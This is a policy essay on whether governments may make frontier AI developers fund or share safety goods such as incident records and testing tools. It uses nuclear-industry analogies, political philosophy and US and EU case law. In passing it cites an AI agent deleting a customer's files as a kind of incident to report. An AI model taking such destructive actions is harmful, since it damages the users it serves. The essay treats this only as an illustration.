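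Who can impose a levy also depends on how votes are weighted. If each company has one vote, many small companies can impose a levy that falls mostly on a few frontier developers. If votes are weighted by payment, as in Los Angeles, the frontier developers could impose one on everyone else. Brooks found little sign of large owners coercing small ones, since every district that passed had more than two thirds of the vote. Lawmakers regulating AI could require both a majority of companies and a majority weighted by payment, much as some oil states require a large majority before forcing the remaining owners into a shared field.

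People who have no vote can also lose. L.A. Taco's *Study* (2018) describes a Berkeley law school report that accused California's districts of harassing homeless people and pushing for policies such as confiscating their possessions. *The Privatization of Public Safety in Urban Neighborhoods* also warns that the districts may not fully consider residents' interests. If only developers voted on a safety levy, they might neglect dangers to the public and spend the money on tools that prevent embarrassing answers.

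### Industry bodies that companies can't avoid

The history of FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, shows how a voluntary association can become compulsory. In 1938 Congress allowed securities brokers to form associations to police their own members. Brokers could stay out, but the association they formed could stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. In 1983 Congress required almost all brokers that deal with the public to join. FINRA took over from that association in 2007. It charges its members fees, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. No law would require AI developers to join the planned Standards Authority, which is modelled on FINRA.

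Companies that run American nuclear plants must in effect join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no statute requires it. Utilities created INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its 22 members include every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a utility needs INPO membership to buy a policy from the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

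INPO produces shared safety goods much like those AI developers could produce. Its incident reports include recommendations for preventing similar events across the industry, as an executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Utilities pay for its work, and their chief executives form its board. The utilities also contribute in kind by lending employees, including some who inspect other companies' plants, according to a presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO.

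For a body run by the industry, INPO conducts tough inspections. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told E&E News (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that they were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. INPO also once gave the regulator damaging information about a plant owner, and two top executives were removed as a result.

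The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began. That is encouraging, but government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so we can't credit INPO alone.

### Making every operator pay for one accident

Nuclear operators also have to share the cost of each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much an operator could owe the public after an accident, which encouraged private companies to invest in nuclear power. Today the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, owners must split the rest equally across all the country's large reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums.

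If a reactor accident caused $3.35 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $2.85 billion, at $30 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would pay $300 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. This shared layer would raise at most about $15 billion, and owners can pay in annual instalments.

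A similar rule for AI would make frontier developers pay part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. It would help compensate victims and give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But it might not lead them to act before an accident. Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, but the nuclear operators didn't set up INPO or their mutual until after Three Mile Island. Operators owe only a small share of the excess for each reactor and may never have to pay it, so the liability is easy to ignore.

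The operators had ordinary liability insurance from a specialised insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, before Three Mile Island, but that didn't prevent the accident either. Outside investors own such an insurer, whereas the operators own their mutual, so the operators gain directly when the mutual prevents losses. Trout sees this as one reason the mutual may be better at making operators police each other.

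Frontier AI lacks much of what has made INPO effective. Developers have no mutual insurer and little catastrophe cover that any insurer could withhold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence, and utilities know they will face stricter rules if INPO fails, but no American agency licenses frontier developers. Trout sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has a very long way to go, partly because competitors have trouble trusting each other and must worry about antitrust law.

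Many nuclear utilities have served separate areas, so a safety lesson that helps one utility rarely draws customers away from another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Three Mile Island also convinced nuclear operators that one company's accident could hurt them all, and AI developers have had no comparable accident. An insurance mandate could create a mutual insurer and provide the money, but it probably wouldn't make developers trust each other.

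### Where consent ends

When about 84 of the 100 companies vote for the levy, those companies consent to it. They may want a law that binds them because it also binds the others. The other 16 have not consented, however large the majority. It would be different if they had freely joined an association knowing that its votes would bind them, and could leave without losing anything they had before. A rancher who owes the beef levy under federal law never had that choice.

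A signature doesn't always show consent. A broker signs up with FINRA, but would otherwise have to give up almost all business with the public. A developer would be in a similar position if it accepted a testing scheme because it could not otherwise buy chips or legally required insurance. By contrast, a developer that turns down a new government contract keeps the business it already had.

A developer that is outvoted on a scheme, or that could not stay in business outside it, has not agreed to contribute. Anyone who requires it to contribute needs a justification other than its consent.

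## What could justify making a developer contribute against its will?

A government has the strongest case for making an unwilling developer contribute when the contribution reduces the danger from that developer's own models. The case is weaker when the contribution mostly protects people from other companies' models, and weakest when the developer endangers nobody and sincerely doesn't want the scheme.

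Efficiency alone doesn't justify forcing a developer to contribute. In the earlier example, a levy on 100 companies paid for a tool worth far more than it cost, but about 16 of them expected to lose from it. Those companies can fairly ask why they should pay for the others' gains. The main answers are that they owe a share of the cost of what others provide, that they put people at risk, or that they would have accepted the voting rule in advance.

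### Owing a share of what others provide

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed what is now called the principle of fairness in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in 1964 as a "duty of fair play". Applied to shared safety goods, the argument goes like this:

1. A group of developers bears costs under common rules to provide a good, such as an incident record.
2. Another developer benefits from the good.
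3. Anyone who benefits from such a scheme owes the contributors a fair share of its burdens.
4. The contributors, or a government acting for them, may enforce that debt.
5. Therefore, a government may make the other developer contribute.

Hart based the third premise on equal freedom, according to lecture notes from Pomona College. The contributors have given up some freedom to produce something everyone can enjoy, and a matching duty on the others makes everyone equally free again. On this view, a free rider acts wrongly even if the scheme survives without its help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains.

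The best-known counterexample comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours find a public-address system and decide to broadcast entertainment, assigning each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, since you might rather keep your day free than have a year of broadcasts. If you did have to, people could put you in their debt just by giving you things, for instance by throwing books into your house and then demanding payment.

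Nozick also rejects the fourth premise. Even if you did owe your neighbours a day, it wouldn't follow that they could force you to work it, because people have many obligations that others have no right to enforce.

The philosopher A. John Simmons traced the problem to the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. According to Simmons, people accept a good that they can't avoid only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides it and think the good is worth what they must contribute. A developer that joins a club to read its incident records has accepted a benefit, while one that gains because its rivals' models cause fewer scandals has only received one. Free safety tools fall in between. Downloading one is a deliberate act, but if its makers attached no conditions, the developer could reasonably believe that it owed them nothing.

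In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) replies that Nozick's examples are convincing because the benefits in them are trivial. He imagines a region where car exhaust is making the air hard to breathe, and most residents accept limits on driving. A resident who drives as before owes the same restraint, although he never asked for the scheme. Klosko argues that people are obliged to help provide a good they can't refuse if it is clearly worth what the community gives up for it, everyone needs it for an acceptable life, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

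Incident data probably meet the first condition, since writing up a serious failure takes far less effort than dealing with a repeat of it. Whether everyone needs the data depends on the incident. Records of models that helped someone make a weapon bear on physical security, one of Klosko's examples of an indispensable good, but records of chatbots that misquoted a refund policy don't. Testing tools are less likely to be indispensable, because developers can often replace one test suite with another. A test for dangerous biological knowledge might qualify if it had no substitute. Whether the third condition is met depends on how a law divides the burden.

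Klosko would also let a scheme that supplies an indispensable good include some merely useful ones, as long as the whole package remains fair and worth the burden on contributors. An incident system built around serious dangers could therefore cover lesser failures too. But he doubts that adding more merely useful goods to a bundle can make it indispensable, so twenty convenient tools would give a government no stronger claim to a developer's contribution than one would.

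Even where a safety good meets all three conditions, the argument doesn't justify charging developers in particular. If everyone needs protection from dangerous AI, then everyone who gets it owes a share, and a general tax would collect those shares at least as well as a levy on AI companies. Developers do gain extra benefits, such as avoiding the backlash from a rival's disaster, but these are commercial advantages rather than necessities of life, so charging developers more than other businesses would need a different justification.

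### Putting other people at risk

The obvious difference is that bakeries don't build dangerous models:

1. A developer's models expose other people to serious risk.
2. Anyone who exposes others to serious risk owes them reasonable precautions, whether or not the precautions benefit the person taking them.
3. A government may enforce this duty.
4. Therefore, a government may make the developer take reasonable precautions.

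A developer can't escape this conclusion by saying that it doesn't value safety work, because the duty doesn't depend on what the developer gets. Even Nozick accepts something close to this. He writes that if a manufacturer wants to use an efficient but very risky process, people living near the factory needn't compensate it for having to use a safer one. But he thinks an epileptic who is forbidden to drive is owed compensation by those who gain safety from the ban, because almost everyone drives and losing the right to do so is a serious disadvantage. Training a frontier model seems much closer to the manufacturer's case, though Nozick admits that the line is hard to draw, since using a dangerous process is also one way of earning a living.

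The harm argument directly supports duties about a developer's own models, such as testing them, letting outsiders check them and reporting when they go wrong, but not a duty to pay for a tool that others will use on their models. A developer that has tested its own models thoroughly can say that it has taken its precautions and that its rivals should pay for theirs.

One way to close this gap is to add a premise about the risk that remains after testing. Even careful testing misses things, so a developer that releases a powerful model still exposes the public to some danger. If it owes something for that danger, funding work to reduce it is a sensible form of compensation. Similarly, Nozick thinks airlines should compensate people for airport noise if the flights are worth having, perhaps by paying to soundproof their houses.

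This premise also implies that a levy should rise with the danger a company's models pose, and that the money should go towards reducing dangers of that kind. Even a small company might owe a lot if its model were dangerous. A company with a harmless product would owe very little, even if it had a large revenue and used the shared tools every day.

Another possible premise is that developers create some risks jointly. When one lab speeds up, its rivals may cut their own testing to keep pace, and nobody can tell whose haste caused a particular accident. Nozick considers a similar case, in which many people do something that is dangerous only when enough of them do it. He doubts that any group has the right to choose who must stop. A levy on all developers in proportion to risk would partly avoid this objection, because nobody would have to choose which developers must stop.

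The argument for requiring developers to share incident data has a smaller gap. If a developer discovers an attack that works on its own model and suspects that it works on others, staying silent leaves people in danger that a short report could reduce. The argument still needs the premise that someone who learns of a serious danger through their own risky business must warn those who could prevent it. That seems easier to accept than a general duty to pay for rivals' safety, at least when the warning takes little time or money and doesn't reveal a trade secret to rivals.

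### A rule that everyone would have chosen

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell started instead from the taxpayer's right to refuse. DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes his view that forcing someone to pay for an activity that doesn't further their interests would seem "a blatant injustice". Wicksell therefore wanted public spending to require unanimous approval. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that this would guarantee everyone benefits in line with what they paid. But unanimity would make agreements too hard to reach, so he settled for a majority of three quarters or seven eighths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*.

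James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) turned this compromise into a theory in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They suppose that people choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. Each person expects two kinds of cost, and the best rule minimises their sum. The cost of being outvoted falls as the rule requires more votes, and reaches zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a harmful decision. The cost of reaching agreement rises, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining voter can demand large concessions for a vote that nobody else can supply.

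Suppose twelve developers need a rule for decisions about shared safety work. With invented figures, each developer's expected costs might look like this:

| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $0.3 million | $6.3 million |
| 7 | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| 9 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
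| 10 | $0.9 million | $2.6 million | $3.5 million |
| 12 | $0 | $9 million | $9 million |

In this example, the best rule requires nine votes, a share that matches one of Wicksell's own fractions. Other figures would give a different answer, and Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority.

All twelve developers could agree unanimously to the nine-vote rule, although each knows that it will sometimes lose. As *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's next chapter, explains, each compares its own expected losses when outvoted with its own savings on bargaining over many future decisions. Nobody has to decide whether one developer's gain outweighs another's loss. The argument for compulsion is then:

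1. If developers didn't know which votes they would lose, they would all accept a rule that lets a large majority bind the rest.
2. A developer must obey decisions made under a rule that it would have accepted in those circumstances.
3. Therefore, a government may enforce the majority's decision on a developer that voted against it.

The first premise fits real developers poorly, because a company already knows whether it publishes its models' weights, whether it is large or small, and roughly who its allies are. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where people can predict permanent coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage. The analysis fits a long series of varied decisions, such as which tests to fund each year, better than a single vote to charge a known minority.

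The second premise is weaker, because none of these developers agreed to anything. Garrett's *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of David Schmidtz's book *The Limits of Government*, reports that Schmidtz, a philosopher, rejects this use of imaginary consent. An agreement that never happened can't show that an institution arose fairly. If the institution has good results, those results justify it and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. David Estlund has tried to repair the argument by treating a refusal as void when refusing is morally wrong. But this requires explaining why refusing is wrong, and for a developer the likely explanations are again fairness and harm.

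I think Buchanan and Tullock are more useful as a guide to voting rules than as a source of obligation.

They would require a larger majority for decisions that take away property rights, just as a zoning board may need near-consensus among neighbouring owners before it changes how someone can use a plot of land. By the same reasoning, a vote to make developers hand over code or open their models to rivals should need more support than a vote for a small levy.

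### Honest holdouts

A law aimed at free riders also reaches companies that really don't want the good. Schmidtz calls people in this position honest holdouts, and Garrett sets out his argument as three cases:

- If there are no honest holdouts, nobody needs coercion. A contract that takes effect only when everyone signs will do.
- If there are some and the organisers can identify them, the organisers can leave them out and require everyone else to sign.
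- If there are some and the organisers can't identify them, coercion may be necessary, but it uses some people as a means to other people's ends.

Klosko (1992), reviewing the same book, objects that a free rider can pretend to be an honest holdout. Schmidtz largely accepts the practical point. In *Public goods and the justification of political authority*, Schmidtz (1988) says that the messiness of the real problem may make coercion necessary, but also makes justifying it messier. AI developers belong in the third case, because outsiders can't see what a shared good is worth to each company.

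Suppose five companies that keep their models private set up a testing pool, and a government orders a sixth developer, which publishes its models' weights, to join at a cost of $5 million a year. The sixth developer believes that outside researchers already test its models better than the pool would, that the tests favour safeguards that work only on a company's own servers, and that its rivals will use the results to argue against open weights. This developer is like another of Nozick's neighbours, who would rather hear the Talmud than philosophy on the radio and refuses to help because helping would make the programme harder to change.

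If the developer is right about the tests, the pool fails Klosko's condition of fair distribution, and the developer owes it nothing on grounds of fairness. If the developer is sincere but mistaken, it is less clear whether it owes anything. Klosko observes in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that people lose nothing by refusing a good they will get anyway, so a refusal is poor evidence of what they want. He would require the refuser to explain how it would cope without the good. The open-weight developer could point to its outside researchers, but it would struggle to give a similar answer about incident data, because no company can recreate its rivals' records.

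Klosko also warns that people adapt their beliefs to their interests. Open-weight developers tend to think openness is safe, while their rivals tend to disagree. Neither should have the final say on whether the other's objection is reasonable.

The developer's doubts matter much less if its models are dangerous. If one of them could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer owes the public adequate testing, however little it values the pool. But that duty doesn't require it to use its rivals' tests if another method works just as well.

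### Can a company refuse as a person can?

Nozick's neighbour attracts sympathy largely because he would lose a day of his life. Klosko thinks that making people sweep streets or mow lawns comes close to forced labour, which makes such examples persuasive. By contrast, a company that pays a levy loses money, and an engineer it must lend to a testing pool is paid and can resign. The law also creates companies and limits their owners' liability, so legislators have more reason to attach conditions to companies than to people.

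Conscience also gives companies less protection than it gives people. Klosko would excuse a devout pacifist from obligations based on receiving national defence, if pacifism was as central to the pacifist's life as belief in God is to a religious person's. A company cannot hold a belief in this way, though its founders and staff can. A law could respect their beliefs by letting an individual engineer decline a task while still requiring the company to pay.

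But companies' objections still count, because people bear the losses. A levy reduces what owners receive and may lead to layoffs, and a scheme that favours large labs may leave customers with fewer choices. A company can also object to unequal treatment. Some developers are not companies, such as a volunteer who maintains a small open model at home. The volunteer has the full claim of a person, and forcing them to give up their evenings would need a much better justification than imposing a levy on a corporation. Companies' constitutional rights are a separate, legal question.

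### Compensation, exit and a voice

Compensation could remove the objection in principle. Buchanan and Tullock define full compensation as whatever payment would secure someone's agreement. In the example of the 100 companies, the 16 losers would lose about $1.3 million in total and the other 84 would gain about $35 million, so the winners could cover every loss with less than 4 percent of their gains. But if a company could collect compensation by saying that it disliked the tool, many of the winners would say so too.

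A government could instead compensate developers for costs it can check, such as staff time or protecting trade secrets. It needn't pay a developer to take reasonable precautions with its own dangerous models, just as the neighbours needn't pay the manufacturer to take precautions. Compensation matters most when a developer has to do more than the risks it creates would justify.

Being free to leave helps a developer only if it can stay in business afterwards, so a law could let it make an equivalent contribution instead. For example, an open-weight developer could skip a shared testing pool if it published its own tests and results, at roughly the same cost and with comparable protection for the public. This would also help to distinguish developers with sincere objections from free riders, since a company that only wanted to save money would gain nothing by opting out. It would work less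 well for incident data, because every separate system leaves a gap in the common record.

Giving contributors a say in the scheme partly answers the complaint from Nozick's neighbour, because they can try to change what they contribute to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can owe a share of a scheme and still campaign to reform it. But a vote does little for a developer that is always outvoted. Open-weight and small developers might need reserved seats, a right of appeal to someone outside the industry, or an expiry date that forces the majority to seek support again.

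Even then, some companies would sincerely object. A company with harmless models might have a vote, find no alternative that suits it, and still prefer to keep its money. Charging it would make it pay for other people's safety, much as people without children pay for schools. That may be acceptable when the payment is small and the protection is important, but legislators would have to defend it on those grounds, not by claiming that the company secretly wants what it is paying for.

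## Do governments have the legal power to compel contribution?

In the United States and the European Union, governments can generally charge AI developers money, demand information from them and inspect their models. They have much less freedom to pass one developer's secrets to its rivals, or to make a developer publish opinions it rejects. Courts have ruled on few AI laws, so most guidance comes from cases about other industries, including pipelines, pesticides, raisins and beef.

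### Payments

The US Congress can tax and regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court considered both powers in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about a law that made most Americans buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices thought Congress couldn't use its commerce power to push people into a market they had stayed out of, but a different majority upheld the penalty as a tax. A company that already sells AI models would find it hard to argue that it had stayed out of the market.

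A tax raises money for whatever the legislature chooses, while a regulatory fee covers the cost of regulating the people who pay it or of giving them something, such as a licence. The difference mostly affects what an agency can do on its own initiative. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Federal Communications Commission had charged cable companies 30 cents per subscriber to recover its costs. The Supreme Court interpreted the commission's authority as allowing it to charge companies only for the value they themselves received, because charging them for benefits to the public would come close to taxation. An agency that used a general fee power to fund pooled red-teaming could lose in court for the same reason.

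Congress can explicitly authorise the wider charge. It told the Department of Transportation to make pipeline operators pay for federal pipeline safety programmes. One operator objected that this let an agency set a tax. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the charge was valid whether it was a tax or a fee.

The charge at issue in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is even closer to a levy for shared AI safety goods. Interstate phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and a private non-profit helps estimate how much the fund needs. The Court upheld the system six to three because Congress had defined the fund's purposes and limited contributions to what those purposes required, and because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. Congress could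 therefore probably make developers pay for safety tools even if a private body, such as the planned Standards Authority, drafted the budget, as long as a federal agency could overrule it.

A levy based on models that a company trained and retired years earlier would be legally riskier. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that had left coal mining in 1965 and later faced a new charge for retired miners' health care. The five justices in the majority disagreed about which part of the Constitution the charge violated, but a levy on retired models would still invite the same challenge.

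The EU has less power to raise money. The AI Act rests mainly on a treaty article about the internal market, which doesn't cover taxes, and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member state. But the EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court didn't reject the fee itself, and gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake. A similar fee could probably pay for officials to supervise AI developers. A charge to fund open tools that anyone may download would be harder to describe as a supervisory fee, though member states could impose one themselves.

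### Paying for someone else's message

A levy that pays for speech can also violate the First Amendment. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a federal programme charged mushroom companies up to a cent per pound, mostly to advertise mushrooms in general. United Foods wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. The Court ruled for the company because advertising was the programme's main purpose. Four years earlier, the Court had upheld compulsory payments for advertising California fruit, whose growers already had to market their crops under a much broader set of rules.

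In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court upheld the dollar-a-head beef levy because the advertisements it funded were the government's own speech. Congress had set the overall message, and the Secretary of Agriculture could approve or reject every word. Taxpayers can't refuse to fund government speech just because they disagree with it. The mushroom programme was organised in much the same way, but in *United Foods* the government raised this argument too late for the Court to consider it.

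Most safety spending would buy tests and software, so an objector would have a weaker case than United Foods did. But if a developer-funded body published reports arguing that open-weight models are unsafe, an open-weight developer could object to paying for them. Congress could reduce this legal risk by giving a federal agency control over what the body publishes, or by making publications a small part of a wider regulatory scheme. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Court let a state bar spend lawyers' compulsory dues on regulating the profession and improving legal services, but not on unrelated political causes.

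### Information that belongs to a company

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to safety data. A company must register a pesticide and submit data on its health and environmental effects before selling it in the United States. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. It challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

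In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on the protections the law provided when the company submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would publishing the data or using it for rivals be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
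| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality, and no use for rivals without consent, for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After September 1978 | A period of exclusive use for some data, then use by rivals that offered to pay; publication of safety data | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms when it chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. The Court also refused to block the law. A company can normally sue for payment when the government takes its property for a public purpose, so a taking may make a sharing rule expensive for the government without stopping it.

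In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government made a similar argument about raisins and lost. To support prices, federal rules made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one season. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused, the government demanded almost $700,000. The Court held that the rules took the Hornes' property. It rejected the government's argument that growers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins, because selling raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous chemicals, isn't a special government benefit.

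A developer ordered to share its test results would argue that AI models are like raisins, since companies have never needed permission to sell software. The government would compare the most capable models to pesticides, because both can seriously harm people who never bought them. This comparison would be stronger if Congress first required a licence for frontier models and stated in the same law what the government would do with the data.

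But a regulator's good intentions may not be enough to justify forced disclosure. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists if that could help public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that publishing them would be a taking because it would destroy the value of the companies' recipes. An order to publish a model's weights might fail for the same reason. A short account of how an AI agent deleted a customer's files is much less likely to contain a valuable secret.

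### Statements that a company must make

Free-speech protections can limit forced disclosure even of information that isn't secret. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. It said states may require sellers to state "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their terms, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have extended this approach to health and safety disclosures.

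*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the lenient test. California made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice saying the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court held that this rule probably violated the First Amendment, because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and its subject was highly controversial. California also made unlicensed clinics say they had no licence. The Court rejected that rule too, because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it and the notice was burdensome. But the Court said it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long permitted.

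A law that required developers to share test results would be legally safer than one that required them to share opinions about what the results mean. Reporting that a model helped an intruder enter a network on a particular date looks factual, whereas rating the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe requires judgment. The federal appeals court for California and other western states made a similar distinction in two cases in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made online services assess how they might harm children, even though those assessments went to the state, not the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a duty to report how a platform defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation.

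The government has prevailed so far in an early AI case. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, according to a document described by Roll Call (2026). xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That ruling was preliminary and the law requires only a summary, so the case is weak evidence about whether governments could make developers hand over full test results.

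### Letting testers in

The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before facing a penalty. A few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, get less protection. AI development probably isn't one of them yet, so a law that let officials inspect models should let developers ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first, except in an emergency.

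Access for other developers' testers would be harder to defend than access for officials. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that the rule took the farmers' right to exclude people, but said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Government examiners in a developer's office would resemble inspectors, while a rival's red-teamers might be more like the organisers. It is unclear whether *Cedar Point* would apply to testers who worked remotely, since they would not enter the property.

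### How EU law balances the same interests

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, and the freedom to conduct a business. EU law can limit both rights, but any limit must have a legal basis, leave the core of the right intact, and be proportionate, meaning that it serves a genuine public interest and goes no further than necessary.

The EU's highest court has upheld compulsory sharing for very little payment. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had paid for exclusive rights to football matches, but EU law required it to let other channels use short extracts in the news. It could charge them only the direct cost of providing access, which was nothing. The court upheld the rule because the public had an interest in the news and the extracts could last no more than 90 seconds. A duty to share a few test findings might survive on similar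 reasoning, but a duty to give rivals an entire test suite would be harder to justify.

EU courts also expect companies to be specific about what must stay secret and why. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical trial report because the manufacturer hadn't shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. The ruling is encouraging for sharing AI incident data, although medicines and AI come under different transparency rules.

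Under the AI Act, the Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can use these powers to find out whether one developer's model is safe, but it can't circulate everything it learns, because Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. If lawmakers wanted findings to reach other developers, they would probably have to say so in the Act and limit what the recipients could do with them.

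### The three federal bills

In December 2026, the US Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it, and none would do much for shared safety goods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), places heavier duties on larger companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue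 and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continually. It would then publish the findings, except for trade secrets and anything that could endanger security.

Other developers could learn something from those published reports, but they would learn less from incidents. A developer would have to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would only have to send Congress and the president an anonymised annual summary. The July text would also make large developers pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. None of it would fund testing or tools, and each developer would pay for its own auditors.

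Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that it relies on independent verification organisations, as FRONTIER does, so developers might again pay for the checks on their own models. They describe no requirement that developers fund common tools or show their findings to rivals. But requiring a licence for release would strengthen the government's defence against a takings claim, since Congress could make agreed forms of data sharing a condition of approval, as it did for pesticides. Developers might respond that publishing a model is speech and that the First Amendment restricts the government's power to license speech.

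The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Unless Congress added a fee, taxpayers would presumably pay the evaluators. Evaluators who had tested several companies' models could spot shared flaws, but other developers would benefit only if the evaluators were allowed to warn them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would compensate some victims and encourage caution, but each developer would still pay only for harm caused by its own models. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

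Schiff's separate bill with Senator Jim Banks would allow more sharing of threat information but not require it, according to Schiff's office (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

### When federal law displaces state law

American states can impose their own duties unless federal law overrides (preempts) them. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, and courts can infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws or when federal rules leave no room for state rules. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the department still has to win in court.

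States have some power to regulate developers based elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised almost all of those pigs. California could similarly set safety conditions for AI models sold there, as long as it didn't discriminate against developers from other states.

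The preemption proposed in Congress has narrowed quickly. Roll Call reported that a draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argued that such sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A state levy to fund safety tools wasn't on that list, so it might have survived.

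None of the three bills now pending would override stronger state laws. In a September letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and let states go further. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

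A common federal reporting form would save developers time and make incidents easier to compare than fifty separate state forms would. But if Congress overrode state duties, including existing rules on incident reporting, without imposing equivalent ones, the law would require developers to share less than it does now.

### What a statute would need

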